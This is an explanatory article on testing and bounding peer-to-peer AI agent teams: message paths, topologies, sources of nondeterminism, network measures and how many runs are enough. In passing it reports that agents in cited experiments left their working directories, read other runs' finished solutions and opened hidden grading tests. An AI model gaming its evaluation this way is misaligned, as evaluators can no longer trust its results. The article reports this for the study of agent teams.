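# Testing and limiting unpredictable communication in peer-to-peer AI agent teams

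## Agent teams without a coordinator

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads the text in front of it, writes either an answer or a request to use a tool, and receives the tool's result as further text. This repeats until the model stops or something stops it. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes such an agent as the sum of a model and a "harness", the ordinary code that builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls the tools and keeps track of state. When several agents work together, software also has to start them all and carry their messages. Here, "runtime" means all the software outside the models that does this and executes tool calls.

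Many teams have a coordinator, an agent or program that assigns work or relays messages. In a peer-to-peer team, the agents message each other directly, and none of them routes or approves what the others send. The team's behavior depends on the messages they exchange as well as on the individual agents, and those messages differ from one run to the next, even with the same models and prompts. Checking each agent separately therefore misses much of the team's behavior.

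### What an agent has in its context

Apart from what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, a model can use only its context, the text it reads before it writes its next words. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt which states that a company has a new chief executive. The model will use that fact for the session, but its weights don't change, so the next user who asks gets no benefit. Likewise, what one agent in a team finds out is unavailable to another agent until some text adds it to that agent's context.

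The AI Village, a long-running experiment by the research initiative AI Digest, shows what an agent's working context can contain. Its 27 agents share a group chat, email and online documents. According to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, each agent starts a session with a prompt that contains its identity, a description of the Village, its tools, its current goal, recent chat messages, its own memory file and a limited history of its computer session. It takes one action at a time, and after 40 actions it chooses what to add to the memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent writes a summary and continues from that summary. Two agents in the same chat can therefore have quite different records of what happened the day before.

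A message from a peer enters this context as more text. In the *Mind Viruses* (2026) experiments, the runtime placed it in the prompt at the start of the receiver's turn, under a heading with the sender's name. OpenAI's runtime uses a short form with labelled fields for the message type, recipient, sender and payload. Such labels help the model distinguish a peer's message from a user's instruction, but they don't determine whether the model follows the message, ignores it or misreads it.

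All three happen. In the Village, one agent proposed an artwork visible from space, another cut the idea down to a scavenger hunt for humans, and the rest then took up and enlarged each other's suggestions. Within five minutes the plan included buried time capsules, environmental sensors and a schedule across 24 time zones. Ignoring is common too. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the lead agents of some teams replied to only 9–20% of their workers' questions. (The count is strict, since a reply had to come before the worker's next message, and a lead could have used a question without answering it.)

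Agents can also see hidden messages where there are none. In a Village game, secret saboteurs had to hide a reference to an egg in shared code. The agent DeepSeek mistook GPT-5's untidy indentation for a coded signature, and the group voted GPT-5 out. Bădică and colleagues point out that older multi-agent systems used formal languages partly to avoid misinterpretation, and that natural language is more flexible but lacks that protection.

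### The path of one message

Suppose agent A calculates the tax on an invoice, agent B formats the invoice, and A needs to tell B that the tax figure will be unrounded. The tools below follow the set-up in *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026), where each agent ran as a separate process with one tool for sending messages and one for collecting them.

1. A's model writes a call to the send tool, with B's name and the text of the message. So far nothing has left A.
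2. The runtime checks the call and stores the message, together with its sender, recipient, size and time. A receives a confirmation or an error.
3. The message waits. B may be in the middle of another tool call, or may have finished its work.
4. On a later turn B calls the collecting tool, and the runtime adds the text to B's context.
5. B's model writes its next step from everything in that context, of which A's message is one part. It may change the formatting code, reply, message a third agent, or carry on as before.

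The second step can fail often. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, the runtime rejected about half of the messages from workers using the model Luna, usually because the call put the recipient under the wrong argument name or addressed an agent that did not exist. It rejected at most 1% of messages from workers using two other models, Sol and Terra.

Runtimes differ most at the third and fourth steps. OpenAI's send tool queues a message without starting a new turn for the receiver, while a separate tool assigns further work and does start one. *Mind Viruses* includes a variant in which an agent receives only a notice that a message has arrived and must call a tool to read it. These choices affect how out of date a message is by the time it has any effect. A's confirmation shows only that the message was stored. B may finish the invoice between steps 2 and 4,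 and A will go on working as though B had read about the rounding.

### Star, chain and mesh

A team's topology is the pattern of connections permitted between its agents. *ST-EVO* (2026), a paper on designing topologies, distinguishes several types. A chain arranges agents in sequence. In a star, one central agent assigns tasks to the others, and a tree extends this over several levels. A general graph allows any set of connections, so it includes the other types as special cases. Its densest form is the full mesh, where every agent can message every other.

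The number of directed channels, counting A-to-B and B-to-A as two, grows faster with team size in a mesh than in a star or a chain. In a mesh of *n* agents, each can send to *n* − 1 others, which gives *n*(*n* − 1) channels. In a star where the coordinator is one of the *n* agents, each of the other *n* − 1 has one channel to the coordinator and one back, which gives 2(*n* − 1). A one-way chain has *n* − 1.

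| Agents | Full mesh | Star | One-way chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 56 | 14 | 7 |
| 16 | 240 | 30 | 15 |

The mesh has *n*/2 times as many channels as the star, so eight times as many at sixteen agents. The star also has a single point, the hub, where one can read or stop every message between agents.

These figures are for open channels, and teams often use far fewer. Destefanis and Aste recorded 1,902 runs of coding teams, all on the same model, and counted two agents as sustained partners when at least one had sent the other two or more messages. On a task where each agent held part of one specification, the average agent in a team of eight had 5.47 sustained partners out of a possible 7. The average was 2.99 when each agent owned consecutive steps of a processing chain, and 0.28 out of 15 on a longer chain with sixteen agents. Workers in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute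 with Teams of Coding Agents* could all message one another, but they sent 6.8–14.2 messages per task to their lead and at most 0.7 to each other, so the team behaved much like a star network with the lead at the center.

A safety assessment should still include the quiet channels, because they remain open and agents may use them in a different task.

Agents can also broadcast a message to the whole team in a single call. This connects no new pairs of agents, but a wrong statement in a broadcast reaches everyone at once. In Destefanis and Aste's runs, messages to a named peer fell from 34.6 per run with eight agents to 12.2 with sixteen, while broadcasts rose from 12.3 to 34.0.

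A shared file persists after its author has stopped, and any number of agents can read it in any order, so a log of messages alone misses what passes through it. Some file channels exist by accident. In the same study's main collection, agents were able to leave their working directories, and although no prompt told them to, they read the team's shared message log in 52 runs and files from a different run in 18, including 16 finished solutions. Anyone who wants to test or limit a team therefore needs to count as a channel any path by which one agent's output can reach another, planned or not.

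### Systems that allow direct messages

Commercial products already work roughly this way. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental, off-by-default feature of the company's coding agent. One session acts as lead and starts and names the teammates, which can then message each other by name. The lead coordinates by assigning tasks, but messages between teammates don't go through it. Each agent's mailbox is a file on disk, and the runtime reports a message as sent only after writing it to that file. There is no broadcast, so an agent has to message each teammate separately to reach everyone. A new teammate loads the project's standing instructions and a starting prompt from the lead, but not the lead's conversation history. The runtime labels messages from teammates as coming from another Claude session, not from the user, and a teammate cannot give consent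 on the user's behalf.

Anthropic also describes a looser arrangement called cross-session messaging, in which one user's separate sessions can pass findings to each other without forming a team.

OpenAI's counterpart, in beta, lets a root agent create subagents, which can create their own, forming a tree. The root writes the final answer. The tool for sending messages accepts any "existing agent" as the recipient, and another tool lists the whole tree. OpenAI does not explicitly say that two subagents of the same parent can message each other, so whether the system counts as peer-to-peer depends on how one reads "existing agent". OpenAI's shorter guide to subagents describes a star arrangement, in which the main agent coordinates the work and combines the results.

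Giving an agent a job title in its prompt does not make it a coordinator. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* describes a company of agents that the journalist Evan Ratliff set up in 2025. He told one of them, Kyle, that it was the chief executive, but the software gave Kyle no control over the other agents, and nothing in their set-up made them follow Kyle. Whether a real coordinator improves matters has to be tested separately.

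### What counts as emergent

People often call the behaviour of agent teams emergent, a word with several meanings in science and philosophy (*Emergence*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For testing, a practical definition of emergent behaviour is team behaviour that did not appear when the agents were tested alone. A tester first runs each agent alone on its own part of the work, then runs the team and looks for new behaviour. Whether a behaviour counts as emergent therefore depends on the tests. If someone later feeds a single agent a scripted message and gets the same behaviour, the behaviour belongs to that agent and the earlier tests were too narrow.

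Emergence in this sense is separate from surprise. Destefanis and Aste did not expect their agents to look for the hidden tests that graded their work. When they repeated some conditions with decoy files in place of the real ones, an agent opened the decoy test file in 80% of runs. But all the decoy runs used teams of eight, so they do not show whether an agent on its own would have done the same. Conversely, an engineer may fully expect two agents to wait for each other forever, and the deadlock is still a property of the pair.

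Emergence also differs from randomness in a single agent. If a model gets a sum wrong one time in ten, a tester can discover this by running it alone often enough. The clearest case of emergence in Destefanis and Aste is an invoice calculation in eight steps. Teams of two and of four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten. With eight agents, one per step, all ten runs failed over whether to round at each step or once at the end, so there was little randomness in the result. The agents discussed rounding in every run but never settled it. One agent's instructions covered passing the tax on unrounded, and the next agent's covered the final rounding. Each agent did its own step correctly. In the smaller teams, one agent had handled both steps and reconciled the instructions itself.

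Kozobarich claims more broadly that many of the AI Village's failures arise from the group and not from individual agents. The incidents make this plausible, but the Village is a field site with no matching tests of single agents, so by the definition above the claim remains a hypothesis.

Philosophers have a stricter notion, weak emergence, that bears on how much testing can achieve. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the external conditions and the rule the system's parts follow, but only by simulation. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their eight neighbours are alive. A living cell survives with two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive with exactly three. Although the rule is simple, Bedau knew of no way to find out whether one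 five-cell starting pattern grows forever except to let it run.

The definition still applies when chance is involved, because Bedau treats each chance event as another external condition. It therefore suits language models, which usually choose their words partly at random. One run of a team shows the result of one sequence of chance events, and a tester has to run the team again to learn about others.

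Philosophers disagree about whether weak emergence is a fact about systems or about us. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* cites Wilson's objection that it can only concern what we are able to know, and defends a reading on which it concerns the system itself. Bedau replies that even a calculator of unlimited power would have to go through the simulation, only faster. A tester doesn't need to settle this, because on either view reading the prompts will not reveal every behaviour. But not every team failure is necessarily of this kind. Someone who had compared the two rounding instructions might well have spotted the risk before the first run, and reading the specifications takes much less work than running the team. That failure was emergent in the practical sense but probably not in Bedau's.

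### Testing, monitoring and bounding

Anyone who wants to use such a team therefore has three tasks, each at a different time. Before the team is used, a tester runs it repeatedly under conditions like those it will meet, to learn what it tends to do. These runs are only a sample, so they may not include a rare sequence of messages.

In monitoring, a person or program follows the trace (the recorded sequence of messages, model calls and tool calls) during use and steps in when something looks wrong. This can catch problems that testing missed, but only if the trace contains the relevant text, which it may not. In OpenAI's beta, for example, the developer's application can read the author and recipient of each message between agents, but the content is encrypted.

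Bounding, which applies throughout, means stating a limit on what the team can do. Either the runtime enforces the limit or someone estimates it from repeated runs. An enforced limit holds whatever the agents write to each other, but it restricts only what it specifies. For example, OpenAI's setting for concurrent subagents, three by default, caps how many can be active at once but sets no fixed limit on the total number or the depth of the tree.

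The first limit on the agents' conversations at Ratliff's company was accidental. Ratliff asked the agents about their weekend and logged off, and they kept planning a hiking trip until they had used up the $30 of credit he had paid in advance. For later meetings, he and his technical adviser gave each agent a limited number of turns. This made the meetings end, but the agents often spent their turns on compliments.

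## Why the same team behaves differently on each run

Two runs of a team differ even when they start with the same models, prompts, tools, number of agents, task and rules. The differences come from randomness in how the model picks its words, the arithmetic of the server that hosts it, the state of the files and services the tools use, and the order in which messages arrive. A tester can remove some of this variation, but the team then usually runs more slowly or under less realistic conditions.

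### Sampling

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a token other than the top-scoring one. At temperature 0, it always takes the top-scoring token.

Random sampling is the easiest source of variation to remove. The tester can set the temperature to 0 or start the random number generator from the same seed on each run, but the request to the model must include the setting. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) reran agents on synthetic compliance and data-repair tasks, and some of the logs recorded a temperature of 0 for Anthropic's models although the requests had left the setting out. He also warns that a seed doesn't guarantee that a remote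 service will return the same output. If the team will later work at a higher temperature, tests at 0 examine a different configuration from the one in use.

Even at temperature 0, reruns are not identical. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentReplay*, gave a single agent two programming tasks and ran each 50 times at that setting. On the task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the longest run produced 7.67 times the average amount of text, and 31 of the 50 runs got stuck repeating tool calls without progress. On the other task, from the astronomy library Astropy, no run got stuck and the longest was 1.80 times the average. (All these runs took the top-scoring token, so they don't show whether random draws would have avoided the loops.)

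### Arithmetic that depends on the server's load

Computers store most numbers in a model to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a simple example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1. The post also describes a test in which adding the same eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different answers.

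A model's output can change between runs because a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its kernels (the small programs that run on the graphics processor) divide up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. The last digits of one customer's logits, or token scores, therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. This usually has no effect, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, it can decide which one comes first. A common earlier explanation was that the many cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order. The post shows that this can't be the full explanation, since the same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on one processor, gave exactly the same result.

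To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which the model wrote that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in the other eight. With batch-invariant kernels, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the ordinary server software and 42 seconds on the better of two batch-invariant versions.

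Two widely used server programs, vLLM and SGLang, soon offered modes of this kind. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how much SGLang's mode slows the server when only one request needs it. With eleven ordinary requests in progress, the server produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the eleven required repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415. Their alternative generates text at full speed and then recomputes it in fixed-size windows. It keeps the tokens that match and, after a mismatch, goes back to the last matching token. More than half of the requests never had to go back, and requests that don't need repeatable output skip the check. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the work to repeatable sizes, so that most of the ordinary fast kernels add numbers in the same order each time.

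But a fixed batch size is not enough for agents. An agent sends its growing context again at every step, and the server may reuse earlier calculations, recompute them, or split a long prompt into pieces. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the logits also stay bit-for-bit identical under these variations, making 784 comparisons for each model and server mode. The table gives the number of exact matches, as a range where two versions of the attention kernel gave different results.

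| Server software | Llama3.1-8B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 784 | 209–447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 402–784 | 291–338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

A mode that worked perfectly on one model failed often on another. A mismatch in the logits doesn't always change the chosen token, and Qin and colleagues don't regard every mismatch as a bug. Their server program, Vosti, comes with a formal proof that the logits depend only on the request's text, assuming that trusted components such as the compiler work correctly. Vosti was slower than the default modes and SGLang's deterministic modes. It runs on only one graphics processor and doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The proof shows that the output is repeatable but doesn't show that it is correct.

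### Providers, tools and files

The Vosti guarantee holds for one model with fixed kernels, compiler and hardware. A company that hosts a model can change any of these without telling its customers, who can't detect the change from their saved prompts and settings. Some providers offer dated model names, which may fix the weights but not the hardware or software. The only complete remedy is to run downloaded weights on hardware one controls, which is possible only when the weights are available. Customers of hosted models can't eliminate this source of variation, but they can run the configurations they want to compare in the same period, so that a change is less likely to fall between them.

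Tools can return different results on each run, and the tester controls only some of the causes. A web search may return new results, a database may have gained a row, or a previous run may have left files behind. Restoring the same files and data before each run removes the leftovers, but only if it covers everything the agents can reach, including other runs' folders, which agents found in Destefanis and Aste's experiments. Outside services are harder to control. Hsu, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran their main experiment without network access in *OpenCollab*, a framework for running teams of coding agents. They could not have done this with another of their task sets, where some tasks need the internet to install software.

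A tester can also supply fixed tool results. Khatchadourian points out that a prepared list of results fails as soon as the agent makes a call the list doesn't cover, so the tester needs a rule for unexpected calls. Tests with fixed results show how the team varies when its environment stays the same, but they show little about how it copes when a service is slow or the data have changed.

A slower tool call can affect a run even if it returns the same text. The agent's next request reaches the server later and joins a different batch. In a team, the delay also has a more direct effect, because a peer's message that previously arrived after the agent's next step may now arrive before it.

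### The order of messages

Message timing can make runs differ even if every model call is perfectly repeatable. Repeatable inference guarantees the same output only when the context is the same, and a message that arrives one step later changes the receiving agent's context.

Leslie Lamport's 1978 paper *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* gave the standard way to reason about this. It defines a relation called "happened before" by three rules. If two events occur in the same process, the earlier one happened before the later one. The sending of a message happened before its receipt. If *a* happened before *b*, and *b* before *c*, then *a* happened before *c*. Lamport calls two events concurrent if the rules don't put either one before the other. The relation is a partial order, which means it leaves some pairs of events unordered, so many complete sequences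 are usually consistent with it.

In the invoice example, the tax agent must send its note about rounding before the formatting agent can read it, but the formatting agent may finish its work before or after reading it. Both orders are allowed, and they can produce different invoices.

The number of possible sequences grows quickly. Suppose three agents each send four messages, each in a fixed order of its own. The whole sequence has twelve places. There are 495 ways to choose four of them for the first agent and 70 ways to choose four of the remaining eight for the second, and the third takes what is left. That makes 495 × 70 sequences, or

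12! / (4!)³ = 34,650.

With two such agents there would be 70 possible sequences, and with four about 63 million. The number falls when agents wait for each other. If the second and third agents send nothing until they have read the first agent's opening message, the number of sequences for three agents falls to a third, or 11,550. If the agents strictly take turns, only one sequence is possible.

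This count covers only the orders in which messages can be sent. The number of different behaviours may be smaller, because two messages to different recipients can often swap places without consequence, or larger, because the count leaves out when each recipient reads its messages. The orders are also not equally likely, since a fast agent will tend to send first. Still, there are too many possible orders for a handful of runs to cover.

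A runtime can remove the differences due to speed by letting one agent work at a time in a set order. But this stops the agents from working in parallel, and parallel work may have been the reason for using a team.

### A team whose members got their turn too late

Hsu and colleagues used a runtime of this kind. Only one agent could run at a time, and a message to a busy agent waited until that agent's turn ended. Each team had two coders and a lead agent, which received a programming task and submitted the result. The lead could message both coders, but they couldn't message each other, so the team was a star network rather than a peer-to-peer one. Each agent could use up to 2 million tokens.

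In one traced run, the lead sent both coders their instructions 12.7 minutes after the start. The tool replied that the coders would run next and that the lead should end its turn if it wanted to wait for them. The lead kept going and wrote the code itself. At 27.2 minutes it wrote that it would now wait for the replies, but it then made five more model calls. Its budget ran out at 33 minutes, before it had submitted anything. The coders started only then. One of them finished a version and reported it to the lead, which had already stopped.

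Every message in this run followed Lamport's rules. If the lead had stopped to wait at 12.7 minutes, the messages would still have followed them, and the coders' work would have arrived in time to be useful. The runtime had removed the effect of two agents racing each other, but the lead's choices still determined the order. The code in this run failed its tests because they used a name that the task description never mentioned, not because of the missing help.

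The researchers picked this trace as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. In their wider experiment, which used the same set-up on 36 tasks, both coders did some work in only 47.2% of runs, and in 54.2% when the researchers extended it to 72 tasks. Each task ran once, so these figures can't separate differences between tasks from differences between runs of the same task. Adding two sentences to the lead's prompt, which stated the budget and what a single agent typically used, raised the share of runs in which both coders worked from 47.2% to 75.0%. Leaving the lead only tools for reading files and adopting a coder's work raised it to 94.4%. The team then followed its intended division of labour more consistently, but the share of tasks it solved fell from 75.0% to 52.8%.

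Time limits also make the outcome depend on speed. The runtime stopped these runs after 90 minutes, and when each agent had 4 million tokens, a third of the runs reached the time limit. Slow responses from the provider's servers could presumably determine whether such a run finishes.

### How small differences grow

A difference of one word rarely stays that small, because each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Gond and colleagues ran 350 prompts one at a time and then again on a busy server, with 512 tokens of output for each. In the typical case the two outputs agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed throughout. After the first difference, though, most requests had almost no further stretch in agreement. (The comparison went token by token, so it also counts a harmless rewording as a difference.)

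In a team, the text also goes to other agents, so one message can change the result. In another OpenCollab trace, the lead was comparing the two coders' solutions. The first coder reported that the second coder's version passed all fifteen of its checks and recommended keeping it. The lead submitted that version, which failed a test that the checks had not covered. If the first coder had tried one more case, it might have given the lead the opposite advice.

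A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose a run consists of 200 model calls, and each has a 1% chance of differing from the earlier run in a way that matters for what follows. The chance that all 200 match is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

Suppose a run makes 200 calls, and each call in a rerun has an independent 1% chance of differing from the original. About 13% of reruns would match the original throughout, and the probability of a complete match would fall below half after 69 calls. If the chance per call were 0.1%, about 82% of reruns would match through all 200 calls.

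The multiplication assumes that the calls are independent, meaning that the chance of a difference in each call stays at 1% whatever happens in the others. Real differences probably cluster. If half of the reruns fall in quiet hours with no risk and the other half in busy hours with a 2% risk per call, the average is still 1%, but about 51% of reruns match throughout. The 13% is therefore an illustration, not a forecast for a particular team. The 1% is also an assumption, and it depends on which differences are considered important.

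### When runs come together again

Runs that diverge early can still reach the same decision. Khatchadourian had Claude Sonnet 4 handle 50 data problems three times each and choose whether to repair the record automatically, quarantine it or refer it to a person. All three runs recorded the same decision on 84% of the problems, but they called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. With another model, on the compliance task, the decision changed between runs in three cases even though the order of tools stayed the same.

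Some of the agreement may be an artefact of the software, which filled in "quarantine" whenever it could not find a decision in the model's answer. The logs don't show where this happened. The experiment also used single agents, so a difference could not spread from one agent to another.

Whether two runs count as converged depends on how their results will be used. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, call two results process-equivalent if they agree on every property that the next step uses. For code, these properties might be the behaviour under test, the files changed and any new dependencies, so two differently written programs can be equivalent. The properties need to be chosen carefully. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, all three runs quarantined a record with a negative price, but only one also called the tool that refers the case to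 a person. The runs are the same for someone who reads only the decision, but not for the person on duty, assuming the call went through.

Runs are most likely to converge when the task allows few acceptable answers, or when a check sends unsuitable work back before anyone builds on it. In a third OpenCollab trace, the two coders independently wrote equivalent fixes, so it mattered little which fix the lead chose. Runs are much less likely to converge once a difference between them has used up something the team can't recover, such as the lead's token budget, or has caused an action outside the team, such as sending an email.

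Similar overall success rates can hide different outcomes on individual tasks. When Hsu and colleagues reran a single agent unchanged on the 36 tasks, its success rate fell only from 69.4% to 66.7%, but it failed three tasks it had passed the first time and passed two it had failed. Runs can also agree on a bad result, as they did for Destefanis and Aste's eight-agent invoice teams.

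## Measuring a team's communication and deciding how many runs are enough

One configuration can produce many different runs, so a tester needs numerical measures of each run and a rule for how many runs to collect. A pass rate reveals little about communication. Two runs can pass the same tests even when one used several times as many messages, and this difference isn't visible in the finished code.

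### A run as a network

Destefanis and Aste turn each trace into a temporal network, a set of nodes connected by timed links, or edges. Agents and files are both nodes. A message is an edge from one agent to another, a write is an edge from an agent to a file, and a read is an edge from a file to an agent. Every edge has a time, a size in bytes and an estimated number of tokens.

Suppose the tax agent in an invoice team writes its rules to a file, and two other agents read the file later. The network gains one edge into the file and two out of it, each marked with the time of that write or read.

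Software outside the agents records their communication. A server logs every call to the messaging tools, the runtime logs the file operations, and a program converts the logs into tables. This method should work with any runtime that logs its tool calls. The token counts for file edges are approximate, because the runtime reports tokens per turn and the program divides them equally among that turn's tool calls.

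### Three measures and a worked example

The growth exponent describes how quickly the number of messages rises with team size. If a team of *n* agents sends about *c* × *n*ᵏ messages, where *c* is a constant, then *k* is the exponent. On a graph with logarithmic axes, *k* is the slope of the line through the data. Doubling the team doubles the messages when *k* is 1 and quadruples them when *k* is 2.

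On one task, teams of two, four and eight agents sent an average of 6.1, 28.5 and 71.3 messages per run. The best line through these three averages has the slope

log(71.3 / 6.1) / log(8 / 2) ≈ 1.77.

The slope is 2.22 between two and four agents but only 1.32 between four and eight, a change that a single exponent would not show.

The other two measures, mean degree and clustering, describe the network's shape. Both count only sustained partners, meaning pairs with at least two messages in one direction. Take four agents, A to D, who send these messages in a run:

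| Sender | Recipient | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 3 |
| B | A | 1 |
| A | C | 2 |
| B | C | 2 |
| C | D | 4 |
| A | D | 1 |
| D | A | 1 |

The sustained pairs are A–B, A–C, B–C and C–D. A and D don't count as partners, even though one may have asked a question and the other answered it, because neither sent two messages to the other.

An agent's degree is its number of partners. A and B have two each, C has three and D has one, so the mean degree is 8 / 4 = 2. The maximum for a team of four is 3.

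Clustering measures how often an agent's partners are also partners of each other. A has one pair of partners (B and C) and B has one (A and C), and both pairs are in sustained contact. C has three pairs, of which only A and B are in contact. D has a single partner, so it has no pair. Three of the five pairs are in contact, so clustering is 0.6. A value near 1 means that the partners form one tight group.

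### Two tasks and 1,902 runs

Destefanis and Aste used Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for all their runs. The two main tasks divide the work differently.

In the shared-specification task, the team writes one Python function that processes orders. The researchers split its specification into four parts: the input and output format, the rules for valid orders, the discounts and the sorting. No agent has the whole specification or knows who holds the other parts. In the chained task, the team builds a series of processing steps. Each agent owns one or more consecutive steps and knows only which step comes just before its own.

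The main teams had one, two, four or eight agents. The researchers also varied whether one agent's prompt named it coordinator, whether the team could use shared files, and whether the agents' instructions overlapped or conflicted. They usually ran each configuration ten times in each collection. A run succeeded only if the finished code passed every test in a fixed set.

The main tasks have only four parts, so in a team of eight, some agents have no part of their own. On the shared-specification task, the four agents without a part sent 62% of the messages. They averaged 13.7 messages each per run, compared with 8.4 for the other four, presumably because they had to ask for everything. Results for teams of more than four agents therefore mix the effect of team size with the effect of a shortage of work. To separate the two, the researchers added chains of eight and sixteen steps, which gave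 every agent in the larger teams its own step.

### How messages grow with the team

On the chained task the exponent was 1.92, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.67 to 2.17. The number of possible channels grows at a similar rate, roughly in proportion to *n*². This does not by itself show that a large team spends most of its effort on messages.

Most of the increase, however, came from agents contacting each other for the first time. On the shared-specification task, messages per channel fell from about 3 in teams of two to 1.27 in teams of eight. These contacts also came early. In one collection, 90% of the sender–recipient pairs that a run used had appeared within the first fifth of the time between its first and last message, at every team size. In the other collection, teams of eight took about three-fifths of that time to reach 90%. Destefanis and Aste call this opening phase a handshake.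 Their network doesn't record what the messages said, so the word refers only to first contact, not to an introduction.

In the long chains, growth slowed as teams got larger. With eight steps, the exponent fell from 1.82 between two and four agents to 0.72 between four and eight, but ten runs per team size were too few for the change to be statistically significant. With sixteen steps and twenty runs per size, teams of four agents averaged 21.4 messages, teams of eight 47.0 and teams of sixteen 46.8, and the change in slope was significant.

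The total stopped rising because the teams of sixteen had largely switched from named recipients to broadcasts, with twelve of their twenty runs using only broadcasts. Counting only messages sent understates the resulting traffic. If each broadcast reached every other agent, the averages given earlier come to about 121 deliveries per run for teams of eight and about 522 for teams of sixteen, which is more than twice as many per agent. Each delivery an agent collects adds text to its context, so a tester should count deliveries as well as messages sent.

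### How the task shapes the network

Teams using the same model formed different networks on the two tasks. These figures are for teams that had no named coordinator, could use files freely, and had instructions that neither overlapped nor conflicted.

| Task | Agents | Mean degree | Maximum degree | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared specification | 4 | 2.92 | 3 | 0.96 |
| Shared specification | 8 | 5.47 | 7 | 0.81 |
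| Chained | 4 | 1.57 | 3 | 0.36 |
| Chained | 8 | 2.99 | 7 | 0.38 |
| Sixteen-step chain | 16 | 0.28 | 15 | 0.03 |

When each agent held a fragment of one specification, nearly every agent talked to every other. On a chain, an agent mainly needs to agree on an interface with its neighbours, and the network stayed sparse. The degree leaves out broadcasts, so the very low figures for sixteen agents don't mean that the team was silent. Even with four agents, 97.1% of messages on the shared specification were addressed to a named peer, compared with 60.7% on the chain.

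The numbers come from two artificial Python tasks and one model, so they may not hold for other work.

### What the network leaves out

An edge shows that a tool call took place, but not what the text contained or whether it changed the receiving agent's next step. In the failed eight-agent invoice runs, the network showed that different agents owned the tax step and the formatting step. Destefanis and Aste also had to read the specification and the transcripts to find the disagreement about rounding.

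The network includes only file operations made through the runtime's own file tools, so it has no edge for files that agents read or write through shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). As a result, the writing of the finished program is missing from the network in ten runs of the main collection.

Even correct counts can mislead. Teams of eight on the shared specification averaged 38.8 file reads per run, but only about fifteen of these were reads of the team's own workspace. Most of the rest were of files the agents were not supposed to need, such as the hidden tests, so the total overstates how much the teams used shared files.

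The shape of a team's communication network is also a weak predictor of success. Runs with more messages failed more often, but the network measures together explained only about a tenth of the variation in results. Trouble could also cause the extra messages, since a struggling team has more to discuss.

### The same prompts in two collections

Destefanis and Aste collected data on all the teams without a coordinator twice, using character-for-character identical prompts. This gave 27 pairs of matching multi-agent configurations for each task.

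The chained task gave similar results in both collections, with exponents of 1.92 and 1.93. The average number of messages in a configuration typically differed by about 7% between the two. None of the 27 pairs differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons.

On the shared specification, thirteen of the 27 pairs did. One configuration averaged 31.4 messages per run in one collection and 2.0 in the other. Eight-agent teams with conflicting instructions used 18.0 different files per run in one collection and 4.3 in the other. The exponent relating messages to team size was 1.76 in one collection (95% interval 1.57 to 1.96) and 2.44 in the other (2.32 to 2.57). Doubling a team multiplies its messages by 3.4 under the lower exponent and by 5.4 under the higher one. Someone with only one collection would have reported a narrow interval and had no reason to doubt it.

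A configuration therefore has a distribution of possible runs, some more likely than others, which can differ in their number of messages and their communication network. Each execution is one draw from that distribution. To describe the configuration, a tester has to estimate the average and spread of measures such as the number of messages and, for safety, how often a run produces something harmful.

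The gap between the two collections is a further problem. Averages of ten runs would differ somewhat even if all the runs were independent draws from one distribution, but thirteen significant differences out of 27 would be very unlikely. Runs in the same collection must have shared something that runs in the other did not, but the study doesn't identify it. Slow change over the months is a poor explanation, because the two collections overlapped in time and the chained pairs agreed even though they were further apart in time. Destefanis and Aste point out that the differences appeared where the task left the agents most freedom to organise themselves. That helps explain why some configurations were sensitive, but it doesn't identify the cause. Possible causes include the provider's servers and files from other runs, which the agents could reach in these collections.

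### What a series of clean runs can show

Suppose a tester is worried that a team will delete a customer's file, runs it ten times and never sees this happen. The true rate might still be well above zero. If the team fails in a share *p* of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%:

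upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For ten runs the bound is 25.9%. It is this high because a team that fails a quarter of the time would still get through ten runs without a failure about 6% of the time.

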